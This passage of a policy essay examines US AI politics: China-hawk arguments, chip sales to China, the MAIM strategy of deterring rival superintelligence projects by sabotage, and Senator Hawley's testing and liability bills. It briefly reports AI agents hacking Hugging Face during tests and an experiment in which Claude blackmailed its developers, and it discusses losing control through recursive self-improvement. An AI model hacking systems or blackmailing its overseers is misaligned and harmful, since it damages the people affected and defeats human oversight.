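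Campaigners with industry money more openly accused safety advocates of working for China, an accusation found in neither the January order nor Vance's Paris speech. The newsletter NonZero described an example from 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders hosted an online discussion of AI's dangers with two Chinese experts, one from Tsinghua University and the other from a Beijing institute for AI safety and governance. Nathan Leamer, the director of Build American AI, complained that Sanders had let in members of "CCP-controlled organizations". The group's backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Marc Andreessen's investment firm.

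Their presence was the only evidence in his complaint, and it proves very little. Anyone who wants an agreement with China has to talk to Chinese experts, so a sincere campaigner and a Chinese proxy would both have invited them. Max Tegmark, who also took part, told the newsletter's podcast that American companies had found "But China!" to be by far the easiest way to avoid regulation. They certainly have money at stake, and Hausenloy reports that technology giants spent a record $61.5 million on federal lobbying in 2024. But self-interest doesn't make lobbyists wrong about China or AI companies wrong about safety.

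### The risk work that the administration kept

Vance told his Paris audience that concerns about safety did not all "go out the window", and *America's AI Action Plan* partly supports his claim. Its official web page lists "Removing Red Tape and Onerous Regulation" among the plan's aims, but it also lists investment in interpretability, control and robustness and the building of "an AI Evaluations Ecosystem". The three research areas all bear on the risk of losing control of AI. Interpretability is the study of how a model arrives at its outputs, control research looks for ways to keep a system within human-set limits, and robustness means that a system behaves properly under attack or in unfamiliar conditions.

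According to the encyclopedia article *AI Action Plan*, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA would run a programme on these subjects with the National Science Foundation and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models. CAISI would also test frontier models with the national security agencies. *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, lists possible subjects for the tests, including biosecurity, weaknesses in critical infrastructure, malign foreign influence and the use of foreign AI systems in the United States. The plan also called for federally funded research institutions to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences.

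This planned work shows that the administration did not think the risks imaginary, but it avoided compulsion. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, classifies the plan as applying primarily to government and not to the private sector. Federal agencies would study and test models, but the plan gave them no power to hold back a release or stop a training run. Steptoe still expected at least some new regulation to follow on national security grounds.

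This division suited two of the factions around Trump. Hausenloy wrote in April 2025 that the hawks who wanted to obstruct China favoured rigorous national security evaluations, partly to build expertise inside the government. He predicted that the accelerationists would accept guardrails once the risks became obvious, but only superficial ones. The July plan gave the hawks the evaluations they wanted and imposed no frontier safety requirements that the accelerationists would have opposed.

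### Selling chips to the rival

Vance had promised in Paris to "close pathways to adversaries attaining AI capabilities", and in April 2025 the administration imposed strict export controls on the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. In July it let the sales resume. Alexander most sharply criticized repeated proposals to sell China more advanced chips directly, none of which had gone through when he wrote. He wrote that some of the people who warned most loudly that safety rules would lose the AI race to China, including Sacks, also supported selling China chips.

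Alexander compared the effect of the safety bills with that of chip sales to China. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had projected that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if there were no smuggling. With smuggling at its usual rate, the ratio would fall to ten, and with large legal sales of advanced chips it would fall to about two. The comparison is loose because these figures cover one year's additions, while Alexander's estimate for the bills starts from the total stock. But the bills would reduce the American advantage by at most 2%, while chip sales on that scale would eliminate most of a year's gain.

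The administration's main defense of chip sales was that they would keep China dependent. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, argued in July 2025 that Chinese developers who could buy American chips would keep building on American technology, and that Nvidia's best products would stay off limits. Sacks made a related argument for selling to the Gulf states, warning against a world that ran Chinese models on chips from Huawei, China's leading chip designer. Mowshowitz replied that any chip can run any model, so buying American chips doesn't commit anyone to American AI, and that Huawei had few chips to spare.

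Alexander doubts that China would stay dependent on American chips. It wants self-sufficiency, and a government that directs its own economy can buy foreign chips while paying Chinese companies to develop domestic ones. Another defence of the sales is that too large an American lead would frighten Beijing into making chips its top priority. Alexander replies that anyone who wants to keep the lead small for that reason can't object to safety rules on the grounds that they might shrink it.

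Whether the administration contradicted itself depends on what it meant by winning the AI race. If the goal was to have the largest ecosystem, selling chips to Chinese developers can count as progress, because it brings them into the American one. But every advanced chip sold increases the danger Vance described, that China builds a dominating AI first. It is hard to defend the sales with the first idea and refuse a pause with the second. The best way to reconcile them was to say that the chips on offer were too weak to matter, but that became harder to maintain in December 2025, when Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a far more powerful chip than the H20, in return for a quarter of the revenue.

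## Deterrence as the hawks' alternative to a pause

Vance worried that Americans could end up ruled by Chinese AI, and Chinese leaders have the same reason to worry about American AI. In March 2025, three Americans based a strategy on that shared fear. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued that neither government would stand by while the other built an AI that could dominate it. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Eric Schmidt had opposed the six-month pause in 2023. Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which labels data for training models.

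The three accept that superintelligence could kill everyone and that China is a rival. But they reject a voluntary moratorium, because armies want some of the capabilities it would stop, such as hacking, and because nobody could catch a government that cheated. They also reject both leaving developers alone and running a crash programme to give the United States a monopoly.

### The commission's Manhattan Project

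The crash programme they had in mind was a proposal from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a panel that advises Congress. In November 2024 the commission urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence. The proposal was the first of the commission's 32 recommendations and gave the Pentagon a role, MeriTalk reports. The programme aimed to surpass anything China had created, according to The Washington Times (2024).

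Hendrycks and his co-authors describe this as a project to build superintelligence, although the commission wrote "artificial general intelligence". The difference is small in practice, because the commission's definition covered systems that would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task", which is close to what most people mean by superintelligence.

The main disagreement is about how China would respond to a crash programme. Such a programme makes sense if China can only race or lose, but Hendrycks and his co-authors think China could also wreck the American project. The original Manhattan Project was secret, but *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) points out that a modern version would need data centres that cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that they are hard to bury. According to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style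 AGI program to outpace China*, the commission also considered the two countries "neck and neck" in critical technologies, with the leader varying by field. If that was right, starting the programme would have announced a bid for dominance without a comfortable lead to protect it.

### How mutual sabotage would work

"Superintelligence Strategy" calls its alternative mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The argument starts from the fear that a state with sole possession of superintelligence could invent weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might even disable its rivals' nuclear forces. A promise to use the system peacefully would not reassure those rivals, because no outside power could enforce it once the state had superintelligence. If the state lost control of the system, its rivals would also be in danger. They therefore have a reason to intervene whether they expect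 the project to succeed or to go wrong.

The moment to intervene is an "intelligence recursion", Hendrycks and colleagues' term for fully autonomous recursive self-improvement. A rival that saw one coming could begin with espionage and covert cyberattacks on the training run. If those failed, it could attack the power supply and, at the extreme, bomb the data centre. A government that foresaw this would expect its bid to fail and would not make one. Hendrycks and colleagues say they are not advocating attacks. They believe governments already have these incentives and want to make the resulting standoff less likely to end in war.

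The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* suggests that AI may follow the same course as nuclear weapons, where the pursuit of a monopoly gave way to a stable balance. But nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to sabotage an AI project before anyone can use it. Hendrycks and Khoja liken it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that MAIM can therefore do without some requirements of nuclear deterrence: the saboteur needs no arsenal that survives a first strike, and the threat can deter even if the victim could never prove who carried it out.

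MAIM needs early warning. Each side must know where the other's large computing clusters are, whether they are running automated research and roughly how far that research has got. Jason Ross Arnold's guest commentary in AI Frontiers, *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that this is harder to observe than MAIM's proponents admit. A satellite can find a data centre, but automated research inside it might look the same from above as serving customers.

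Hendrycks and Khoja propose that states monitor AI laboratories through espionage now and inspections later. They consider security at most laboratories so lax that a capable state can already see inside. They also dispute the claim of another critic, David Abecassis, that a recursion might take only days or weeks. They say most projections put it at months to years, which would leave time to act. Neither side can test its figure before a recursion happens, and a rival that intervenes too late cannot try again.

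### Nonproliferation and competitiveness

Deterrence is meant for great powers and does little against a terrorist group that has no data centres to lose. The authors therefore add nonproliferation, to keep such groups from getting AI that could help with hacking or engineered viruses. Governments would track advanced chips much as they track nuclear material, companies would guard their trained models against theft, and the models would have safeguards against misuse.

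Competitiveness covers what a country may do to get ahead without seeking dominance. The country would use AI in its economy and armed forces, and the United States would make more of its own chips so that a crisis over Taiwan could not cut off the supply. Hawks can accept these two policies more easily than the rest of the strategy. Even Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two of the strategy's main critics, support them.

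The policies partly conflict, because security that keeps out terrorists also keeps out the Chinese spies MAIM relies on to monitor American projects. Delaney notes in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that a government that wanted MAIM to work might choose not to pursue the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could see its projects and disrupt them without missiles. The United States would then be deliberately leaving its best laboratories open to China, although hawks have demanded the opposite for years.

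### Red lines, dispersed computing and escalation

Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that AI has no equivalent of a missile launch. A country could approach superintelligence by "salami slicing", with each training run slightly larger than the last and none alarming enough to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a huge fleet of AIs engineering the next generation on its own is a clear enough line, and that deterrence can work without precise lines. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force, and no rival has tested the exact limit.

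Wildeford and Delaney cite the same American position, from the Pentagon's 2018 nuclear review, as a reason China might not dare to sabotage a data centre. If vague nuclear threats protect the power grid, they may also protect AI projects, which would make the threat behind MAIM much weaker. China's leaders might prefer some risk of American domination to a risk of nuclear war.

An attack might also fail, because developers could spread training across many sites, rebuild what they lost or move underground. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that frontier computing is concentrated today, that its supply chains are fragile and that hardening it would slow a country down in the race. This is a good answer while those conditions last. A commenter defending the strategy under Wildeford and Delaney's article accepted that they might not last, and suggested that a state could threaten to attack any large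 underground data centre while a rival was still building it, long before anyone had started a recursion.

Some critics doubt that even a credible threat of sabotage would deter. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) observed in a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, that a country which stops its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it might as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage would still slow such a country, force it to spend money on defences and reveal its intentions. They add that the danger of war, including attacks launched on bad intelligence, comes from the race to superintelligence and not from their proposals. This is only partly convincing, because a government that has prepared and announced a policy of sabotage is more likely to act on a false alarm than one that has not.

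Other researchers would rather reduce the fear itself. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and assurances in place of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the United States resilient enough to withstand a rival developing AGI first. Lonergan's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (2025) treats the whole idea as part of technologists' hype about military AI.

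How much deterrence matters depends on whether one country can pull far ahead. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in 2025 and thought it could probably steal an American model. A gap that small gives nobody a reason to risk war. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the gap was only months but argue that a recursion, in which AI systems build better AI systems, could make it enormous.

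Delaney tried to put numbers on the argument. He gave a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it. If so, he gave 60 percent to China delaying American development by at least six months through sabotage, and if that happened, 60 percent to the United States backing down. The product is

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25,

or about one chance in four that MAIM happens. The estimates are his own judgement, and the product is sensitive to them: raising each to 80 percent would double it. His threshold of six months is also the minimum pause that the 2023 letter asked for, so on his figures there is a fair chance that sabotage would impose what the letter could not.

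The last of his three estimates depends partly on the hawks. Delaney warns that backing down could look weak and that militarists and China hawks might prevail and escalate instead. He adds that Washington could save face by saying it had slowed down because of its own safety concerns.

### Whether MAIM is a pause under another name

In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, the safety researcher who thought that year's letter too mild, called for an international moratorium whose members would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded, compares his proposal with MAIM. It describes MAIM as a regime in which a country limits AI development at home and threatens sabotage to make its rivals do the same. Delaney likewise describes success as a long joint slowdown negotiated by the two governments.

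Hendrycks and his co-authors place their strategy between accelerating and pausing. They say it would stabilise progress without halting it, and they expect AI systems to improve themselves later, slowly and under supervision. Unlike the 2023 letter, MAIM would let companies train and sell stronger models, but it would forbid them to hand AI research over to machines. That makes it closer to a conditional prohibition than to a pause, and the prohibition would be enforced by sabotage instead of by a court.

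Deterrence could still turn into a pause. Hendrycks and Khoja allow that a recursion might be too close to superintelligence to be a safe place to draw the line, and that states could then agree on earlier lines with wider margins. A line that limited the size of training runs would stop work on the next frontier model.

To a China hawk, MAIM has a great advantage over a treaty that relies on good faith because it does not require trusting Beijing. But it also gives Beijing the same power over American projects that Washington would have over Chinese ones. The United States could keep its lead in chips and models but could never turn it into dominance. Wildeford and Delaney point out that this would lock in the present balance of power. They sketch an alternative in which Washington hardens its data centres, hides its progress and promises massive retaliation for any attack. They call this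 risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without strong coordination on red lines. A hawk who wants to win outright would choose this alternative, though MAIM would be acceptable to one who wants to stay ahead of China.

### Wang's warning in November 2026

On 22 November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on X that "Superintelligence is arriving". Two days earlier Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had claimed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, found with the company's model Claude. Mathematicians were still checking the proof, but independent experts considered it almost certainly valid, according to a Scientific American report cited in The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'*. Wang reasoned that AI research is far less demanding than the Riemann hypothesis, so models would probably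 automate it. His inference is less certain than the proof because AI research also depends on running experiments, and Wang himself listed experimentation among the remaining gaps.

Wang found it "hard to imagine" that people could keep control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", as quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. In 2025, he and his co-authors had singled out this recursion as the activity most worth deterring in rival states. Now he was addressing his own industry, and he called it "lazy" to assume that superintelligence was inevitable and that the only problem was how to build it safely.

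Wang's remedies were mild by comparison. In a second post, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), he cited Meta's months-long delay of its Muse model and the SI Accords, a voluntary agreement that he said all of Meta's peers had signed. He also cited a proposal by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, that laboratories spend the vast majority of their computing power on customers instead of on self-improvement. Zuckerberg's idea is the closest to the 2025 strategy because it limits recursive self-improvement and leaves other work alone. But nothing enforces it, and Wang had co-written a paper that dismissed voluntary restraint between states for that reason.

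Will Fithian, a Berkeley statistician who broadly agreed with the warning, pointed out in a post quoted by Common Dreams that Wang had not said Meta would slow down or that the government should step in. Fithian wanted developers to stop training new frontier models immediately and the United States to negotiate a deal with China to make the halt international. Under his plan, American developers would stop before China agreed to, which is the order hawks object to most.

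## Republican China hawks who want AI regulated

Wang warned about superintelligence but didn't ask the government to act. Several Republicans who also see China as America's main rival want laws that bind AI companies, but they seldom talk about superintelligence. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri has gone furthest in turning that position into bills. In January 2025 he proposed cutting American AI off from China, and that September he proposed mandatory federal testing of the most powerful models. He doesn't fit neatly into any one of Hausenloy's factions, because he wants to obstruct China, as national-security hawks do, and distrusts Silicon Valley, as populists do.

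### Cutting American AI off from China

Hawley introduced the first bill on 29 January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek's cheap new model made American technology stocks plummet. He said in a press release from his office that money and data flowing into Chinese AI would "ultimately be used against the United States" (*Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*, 2025).

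The *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) would ban importing AI technology from China or exporting it there, starting 180 days after the bill became law. Americans could not invest in Chinese AI development, do AI research in China, or collaborate on AI research anywhere with a Chinese university, company or government body. Companies that broke the research ban would face fines of up to $100 million and individuals up to $1 million, and both would lose their federal contracts and grants.

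Much of the burden of the Hawley Act would fall on Americans. Gupta and Reddie (2025), in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, pointed out that American laboratories rely on free, shared software such as PyTorch, a standard toolkit for building neural networks. Engineers at Chinese companies and universities contribute code to it, so a laboratory would have to find those contributions and stop using them or risk breaking the import ban. An American who posted code online would be exporting it once someone at a Chinese company downloaded it. A ban on joint work would also affect a larger share of American research than of Chinese, since 19 percent of American AI papers have a Chinese co-author and 10 percent of Chinese papers have an American one, according to Gupta and Reddie.

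Hawley's definition of AI is so broad that it covers almost any software. A narrower one would spare most programmers, but redrafting would not resolve another of Gupta and Reddie's objections. Chinese engineers already put effort into MindSpore, a domestic rival to PyTorch tuned for Huawei's chips, and Gupta and Reddie argue that this split between frameworks deprives Americans of improvements they would otherwise share.

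Hawley said he wanted to cut China off from "American ingenuity", which implies that Chinese developers depend on it. A hawk who believes that can't also assume that an American pause would leave Chinese AI unharmed. Hawley did not draw this conclusion in his release, and he may not accept it.

### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

On 29 September 2025 Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), which would restrain American developers and does not name China. The bill would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a programme for testing advanced AI systems.

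A system counts as advanced if its developer used more than 10^26 operations to train it. The duties apply to anyone who designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a system for commercial use, and they begin when a developer takes steps to start the training run. The Energy Secretary may propose a different definition, but it takes effect only if Congress approves it by law.

Covered developers would have to take part in the programme and give the department, on request, whatever it needs to run it. That includes the system's code, its training data, detailed information about the model's design and training, and its weights (the numbers, adjusted during training, that make up the model). Nobody could deploy an advanced system without doing both, and deployment includes any release outside the developer's custody, even a free one.

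The fine is at least $1 million for each day of violation, with no stated maximum. A year of violation at the minimum rate would cost $365 million, which is between 0.5 and 1.5 percent of what Scott Alexander expected OpenAI to spend on training GPT-6. A rich company might decide to pay if it could be sure of getting only the minimum fine.

The department would test how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". Hawley and Blumenthal count loss of control and use as a weapon by foreign adversaries as incidents, along with "a significant erosion" of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets. Their definition of loss of control covers any system that departs from its instructions or operates beyond its intended scope, which makes it much broader than the one in the *International AI Safety Report*. A chatbot that ignored an order would meet the senators'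 definition, so the department could report many such incidents without anyone having been in danger.

They also define superintelligence differently from the campaigners. Under their definition, a system must match or exceed people at most cognitive tasks, work autonomously for long stretches towards broad objectives, and potentially be able to modify itself in ways that could escape human control. The first condition is easier to meet than the usual one, because matching people is enough. The last would exclude a highly capable system that could not modify itself.

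The department would study whether the tested systems could reach superintelligence. If that seemed likely, officials would draw up options for "preventing or managing" its development, "including potential nationalization". A law preventing superintelligence would be a prohibition, which the October 2025 statement demanded the following month. Hawley and Blumenthal did not propose one, but they wanted officials to prepare the option for Congress. Within 360 days, the department would also have to recommend a permanent oversight system, including licensing requirements and ways to monitor AI hardware. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

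### Dean Ball's charge that the bill is a veto

Dean Ball, a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI", according to *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* in the libertarian magazine Reason. Ball does not oppose all regulation, since he made one of the safety proposals whose cost Alexander estimated. Reason described the bill in similar terms, writing that developers would have to submit their models for "testing and approval before deployment".

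The bill contains no approval step. A developer that takes part and hands over what the department requests has complied, and it may release its model even if the tests go badly. The department must give the developer a formal report on the risks, but it would need a second law to gain the power to reject a model.

Ball's charge is stronger if he meant delay. Hawley and Blumenthal do not explain what taking part involves, and they set no deadline for finishing a test. A Secretary who wanted to delay a model could keep asking for more documents, or insist that a developer had not taken part until the results were in. The developer would then risk at least a million dollars a day by releasing the model anyway. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) noted that the bill gives the department no power to regulate developers, but called the compulsory disclosure "a de facto regulatory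 scheme" that would certainly grow into an active one. It also noted that the bill provides no new money, which would make slow testing more likely.

The term "veto point" therefore misdescribes the formal powers, but it is a fair warning about how a hostile administration could use them. A deadline for each test, with a right to release the model once the deadline passed, would remove most of the problem.

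Reason raised a small version of the China objection, that companies would spend time and money on tests instead of on keeping America dominant in AI. Alexander estimated the delay from comparable safety bills in days, but he was assuming tests that companies could largely plan themselves. A queue at the Energy Department could last much longer, though developers could keep training the next model while they waited. A hawk might have more reason to worry about theft. The department could request the weights of every leading American model, and a spy who got into its systems could take them all at once. The bill provides for classified testing but sets no security standard for storing what developers hand over.

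Campaigners for a pause would find the bill weak for another reason. It bars only the release of a model, but the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began during OpenAI's own tests. A company could keep training a dangerous model and using it internally without breaking the law, as long as it answered the department's requests.

The bill has attracted little Republican support. The American Institute of Physics's tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, lists one Democratic co-sponsor and no Republican co-sponsors. LegisLetter's page of the same name shows no action since the day Hawley introduced the bill, when the Senate referred it to its Commerce Committee.

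### From children's safety to rogue agents

The day after introducing the testing bill, Hawley and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced a bill that would let people sue over harmful AI systems as they can over other defective products. In a release from his office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), Hawley compared AI to a broken toy car that injures a child. Over the next year, he gave far more attention to children and product liability than to superintelligence.

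In January 2026 Senator Josh Hawley told Axios that talking to parents whose children were harmed after using chatbots had convinced him "to my core" that Congress must act (*Inside Josh Hawley's anti-AI strategy*). He also thought that Republicans should rally around keeping data centres from raising household electricity bills. In April the Senate Judiciary Committee voted 22–0 for his GUARD Act. According to his office, in *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), the bill would ban AI companions for minors and create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or encourage them to harm themselves.

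In June, Hawley (2026) named jobs, data centres and safety as three questions of the day in *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It*. By safety he meant the safety of children. He wrote that the most dangerous frontier of AI was "your child's bedroom", not the boardroom or the battlefield, and he told the story of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents say that ChatGPT coached him towards suicide. He did not mention China, superintelligence or a pause.

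Despite its title, the essay is about people controlling other people. Hawley called AI a tool that could be used for good or ill, and he feared that its owners would rule everyone else. Days earlier he had warned that AI left to itself would "gather power into the fewest hands the world has ever seen", in a speech that his office published as *Hawley Keynotes American Compass New World Gala* (Senator Hawley's office, 2026). People who fear losing control of AI think that a sufficiently capable system would stop being a tool, so breaking up its owners' power would not be enough. Both fears are reasons to regulate AI companies, but only the fear of losing control is a reason to stop building more capable models.

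After the Hugging Face attack, Hawley paid more attention to the second fear. In September he opened an investigation into the incident. The Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face* connected his decision to a former Anthropic researcher's warning that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He and Blumenthal also pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their testing bill. In a letter quoted in Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026), they wrote that swarms of rogue agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such agents could do, and that the industry's own evaluations were not enough. House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess.

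### The liability plan of September 2026

On 30 September Hawley chaired a Senate hearing on attacks by AI agents and presented a new plan. "At the end of the day, they're a product," he said of the agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). He wanted their makers to pay if a reckless design crashed a hospital emergency room or shut down a bank. Sam Altman declined his invitation to attend.

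The next day, Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, had introduced the plan as a bill. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would apply the main federal law against hacking to anyone who knowingly runs an AI agent that recklessly causes damage. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack but failed to build reasonable safeguards. Federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop a hacking offence.

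The phrase "had reason to know" addresses a problem that Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, raised at the hearing. Hacking laws often require prosecutors to prove intent, and legislators wrote that standard for human culprits. Ohm also wanted strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. Hawley's bill is milder because a developer with reasonable safeguards would have a defence.

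Liability makes companies more careful about harms they can afford to pay for. It works less well for a catastrophe that would cost more than the company is worth, because the company loses no more from a vast disaster than from one just large enough to bankrupt it, and nobody could sue after human extinction. Campaigners therefore want a legal ban in place before the harm occurs. Hawley said he did not know whether AI threatened humanity's existence, MeriTalk reported, and he objected to executives who talked about "the end of the world" but did not accept blame for what their products did. His plan does not depend on whether AI is an existential threat, because the agents had already attacked a real company.

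Hawley also objected to the companies agreeing among themselves to slow down. Some executives wanted an antitrust exemption so that they could work together. Hawley replied "no, no, no" to that, to letting them write the regulations, and to any further collusion. Amodei's plan for pacing depends on such cooperation, so Hawley's refusal would make it harder to carry out. But Hawley was rejecting one method of slowing down, and the companies would not need the exemption if the government imposed the same limits by law.

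His view of a pause is unknown. His two main bills, the June essay and the press coverage of the September hearing contain no statement from him for or against one. His being a China hawk is not enough reason to count him as an opponent. His 2025 record contains hints of both support and opposition. He wanted to ensure "American economic superiority" over China, but he also wanted officials to prepare options for preventing superintelligence. The press accounts of the hearing do not quote him using China as a reason to be lenient with American companies.

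Other Republicans on the panel did invoke the race with China. Rick Scott of Florida repeatedly said that the Chinese Communist Party wanted to destroy the American way of life and that the United States had to stay competitive in AI. Joni Ernst of Iowa acknowledged fears about the technology but said, "What we don't want to do is fall behind China." Ashley Moody, also of Florida, was more interested in fraud and harm to children, and asked the witnesses about transparency and incident reporting. Outside the hearing, Senate Majority Leader John Thune was working with Democrats on legislation against catastrophic risks such as AI-assisted biological weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times. Republican interest in regulation therefore went well beyond Hawley, but most of his colleagues on the panel treated the race as a limit on how far regulation could go.

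### The House China committee and Amy Kremer

The House committee on the Chinese Communist Party had already discussed both dangers in June 2025, at a hearing on artificial general intelligence. The hearing was mainly about how to beat China, but Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* found that members also took safety seriously. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of" many of his colleagues. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, brought up an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude resorted to blackmailing its developers. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked about the automation of AI research and later co-sponsored the House bill that would require a kill switch.

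In the exchanges that Transformer published, Democrats made the proposals for restraint. Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois said that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released "until we know it's safe" and promised a bill to require this. His bill sounds stricter than Hawley's, since a model could fail and not be released. Seth Moulton of Massachusetts suggested an agreement like the Geneva Conventions to limit adversaries' most extreme uses of AI. Jill Tokuda of Hawaii asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems. If they might, the United States has a reason to want restraint in China as well as a lead over it, and only an agreement could secure both.

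The same week, John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, joined Krishnamoorthi on a bill to stop the federal government from using Chinese AI models. Like Hawley's decoupling bill, it would not have restricted American developers' own research. Hawks can support such a measure much more easily than they can accept Krishnamoorthi's condition for release.

Amy Kremer, a grassroots Republican who sits on the Republican National Committee, chairs Humans First, a conservative movement against new data centres. On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for a slowdown, she told Fox News that the country needed guardrails to protect children, workers and national security "while making sure China doesn't win the AI race". Womack (2026), in *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race*, also reports that she wants American innovation to "lead the world".

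Kremer did not say in that interview whether a pause would break her condition, though a halt to frontier training is hard to reconcile with it. Humans First wants local people to decide whether and where companies build data centres, and does not support a blanket moratorium on them. It also opposes the use of eminent domain, the government's power to take private land, for the projects. In a Fox News poll that July, 70 percent of registered voters opposed building AI data centres in their area. A town that refuses a data centre may slow AI development slightly, but it does so to protect its land and keep electricity bills down.

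### The defeat of the state-law moratorium

Hawks, populists and safety advocates won their biggest joint victory in the summer of 2025, when they defeated the ten-year ban on state AI laws. Its backers had added the ban to Trump's budget bill so quietly that much of the opposition began only after the House had passed the bill. Marjorie Taylor Greene said she had not known the ban was there and would have voted against the bill if she had.

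Senate rules restrict what a budget bill can contain, so the bar was tied to money, and a state that regulated AI would lose federal broadband funding. Late in June the Senate parliamentarian, who interprets those rules, asked for clarification that a state would risk only its share of a new $500 million, not its share of the whole $42.5 billion programme. Transformer observed that California and New York might decide that regulating AI was worth losing the smaller sum. The change weakened the bar but did not satisfy its opponents.

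Hawley was one of the first senators to attack the proposal, according to Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. MacKenzie told Woolf that Hawley wanted to "burn this proposal to the ground". Hawley, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee reportedly wrote to Thune asking him to take it out. So did Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders and 16 other governors, in a letter to congressional leaders. The governors endorsed Trump's "vision of American AI dominance" but refused to give up the power to protect their citizens. They evidently thought the US could win the AI race while regulating the companies in it.

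After signing the letter to Thune, Blackburn negotiated a compromise with Ted Cruz that would have cut the bar on state AI laws to five years and added some exemptions. Steve Bannon and others contacted her office in outrage, and the deal collapsed. She and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington state, then sponsored the amendment to remove the bar. Her willingness to bargain suggests that she objected more to the bar's length and breadth than to the idea of federal limits on state AI laws.

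The Senate adopted the amendment by 99 votes to one, but that result exaggerates how many senators opposed the bar and gives only a rough idea of how strong the alliance was. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, who had testified about superintelligence to the China committee, recalled that around one in the morning "everyone sort of realised that the votes weren't there". Supporters of the bar could no longer win, so they joined the other side.

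The allies also agreed on less than the margin of the vote implies. They wanted states to remain free to pass AI laws, but for very different reasons. They could oppose the bar on state laws without believing that AI could escape human control or accepting a slower American industry. Rick Scott, one of the Republicans who had expressed dissatisfaction with the bar in 2025, told Hawley's hearing in 2026 that America must keep up with China.

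The industry responded on 26 August 2025, when a group that included Meta, Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz pledged $200 million to two new political committees. The committees planned to target AI-sceptic politicians in the 2026 midterm elections.

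## The October 2025 statement and its signatories on the right

The alliance that defeated the bar on state AI laws had agreed only on what it opposed. On 22 October 2025, eight weeks after the industry announced $200 million for political committees, the Future of Life Institute published a statement on superintelligence that gave people on the right a proposal to support. Steve Bannon signed it, and so did a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and one of Trump's earliest evangelical advisers.

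### One sentence and two conditions

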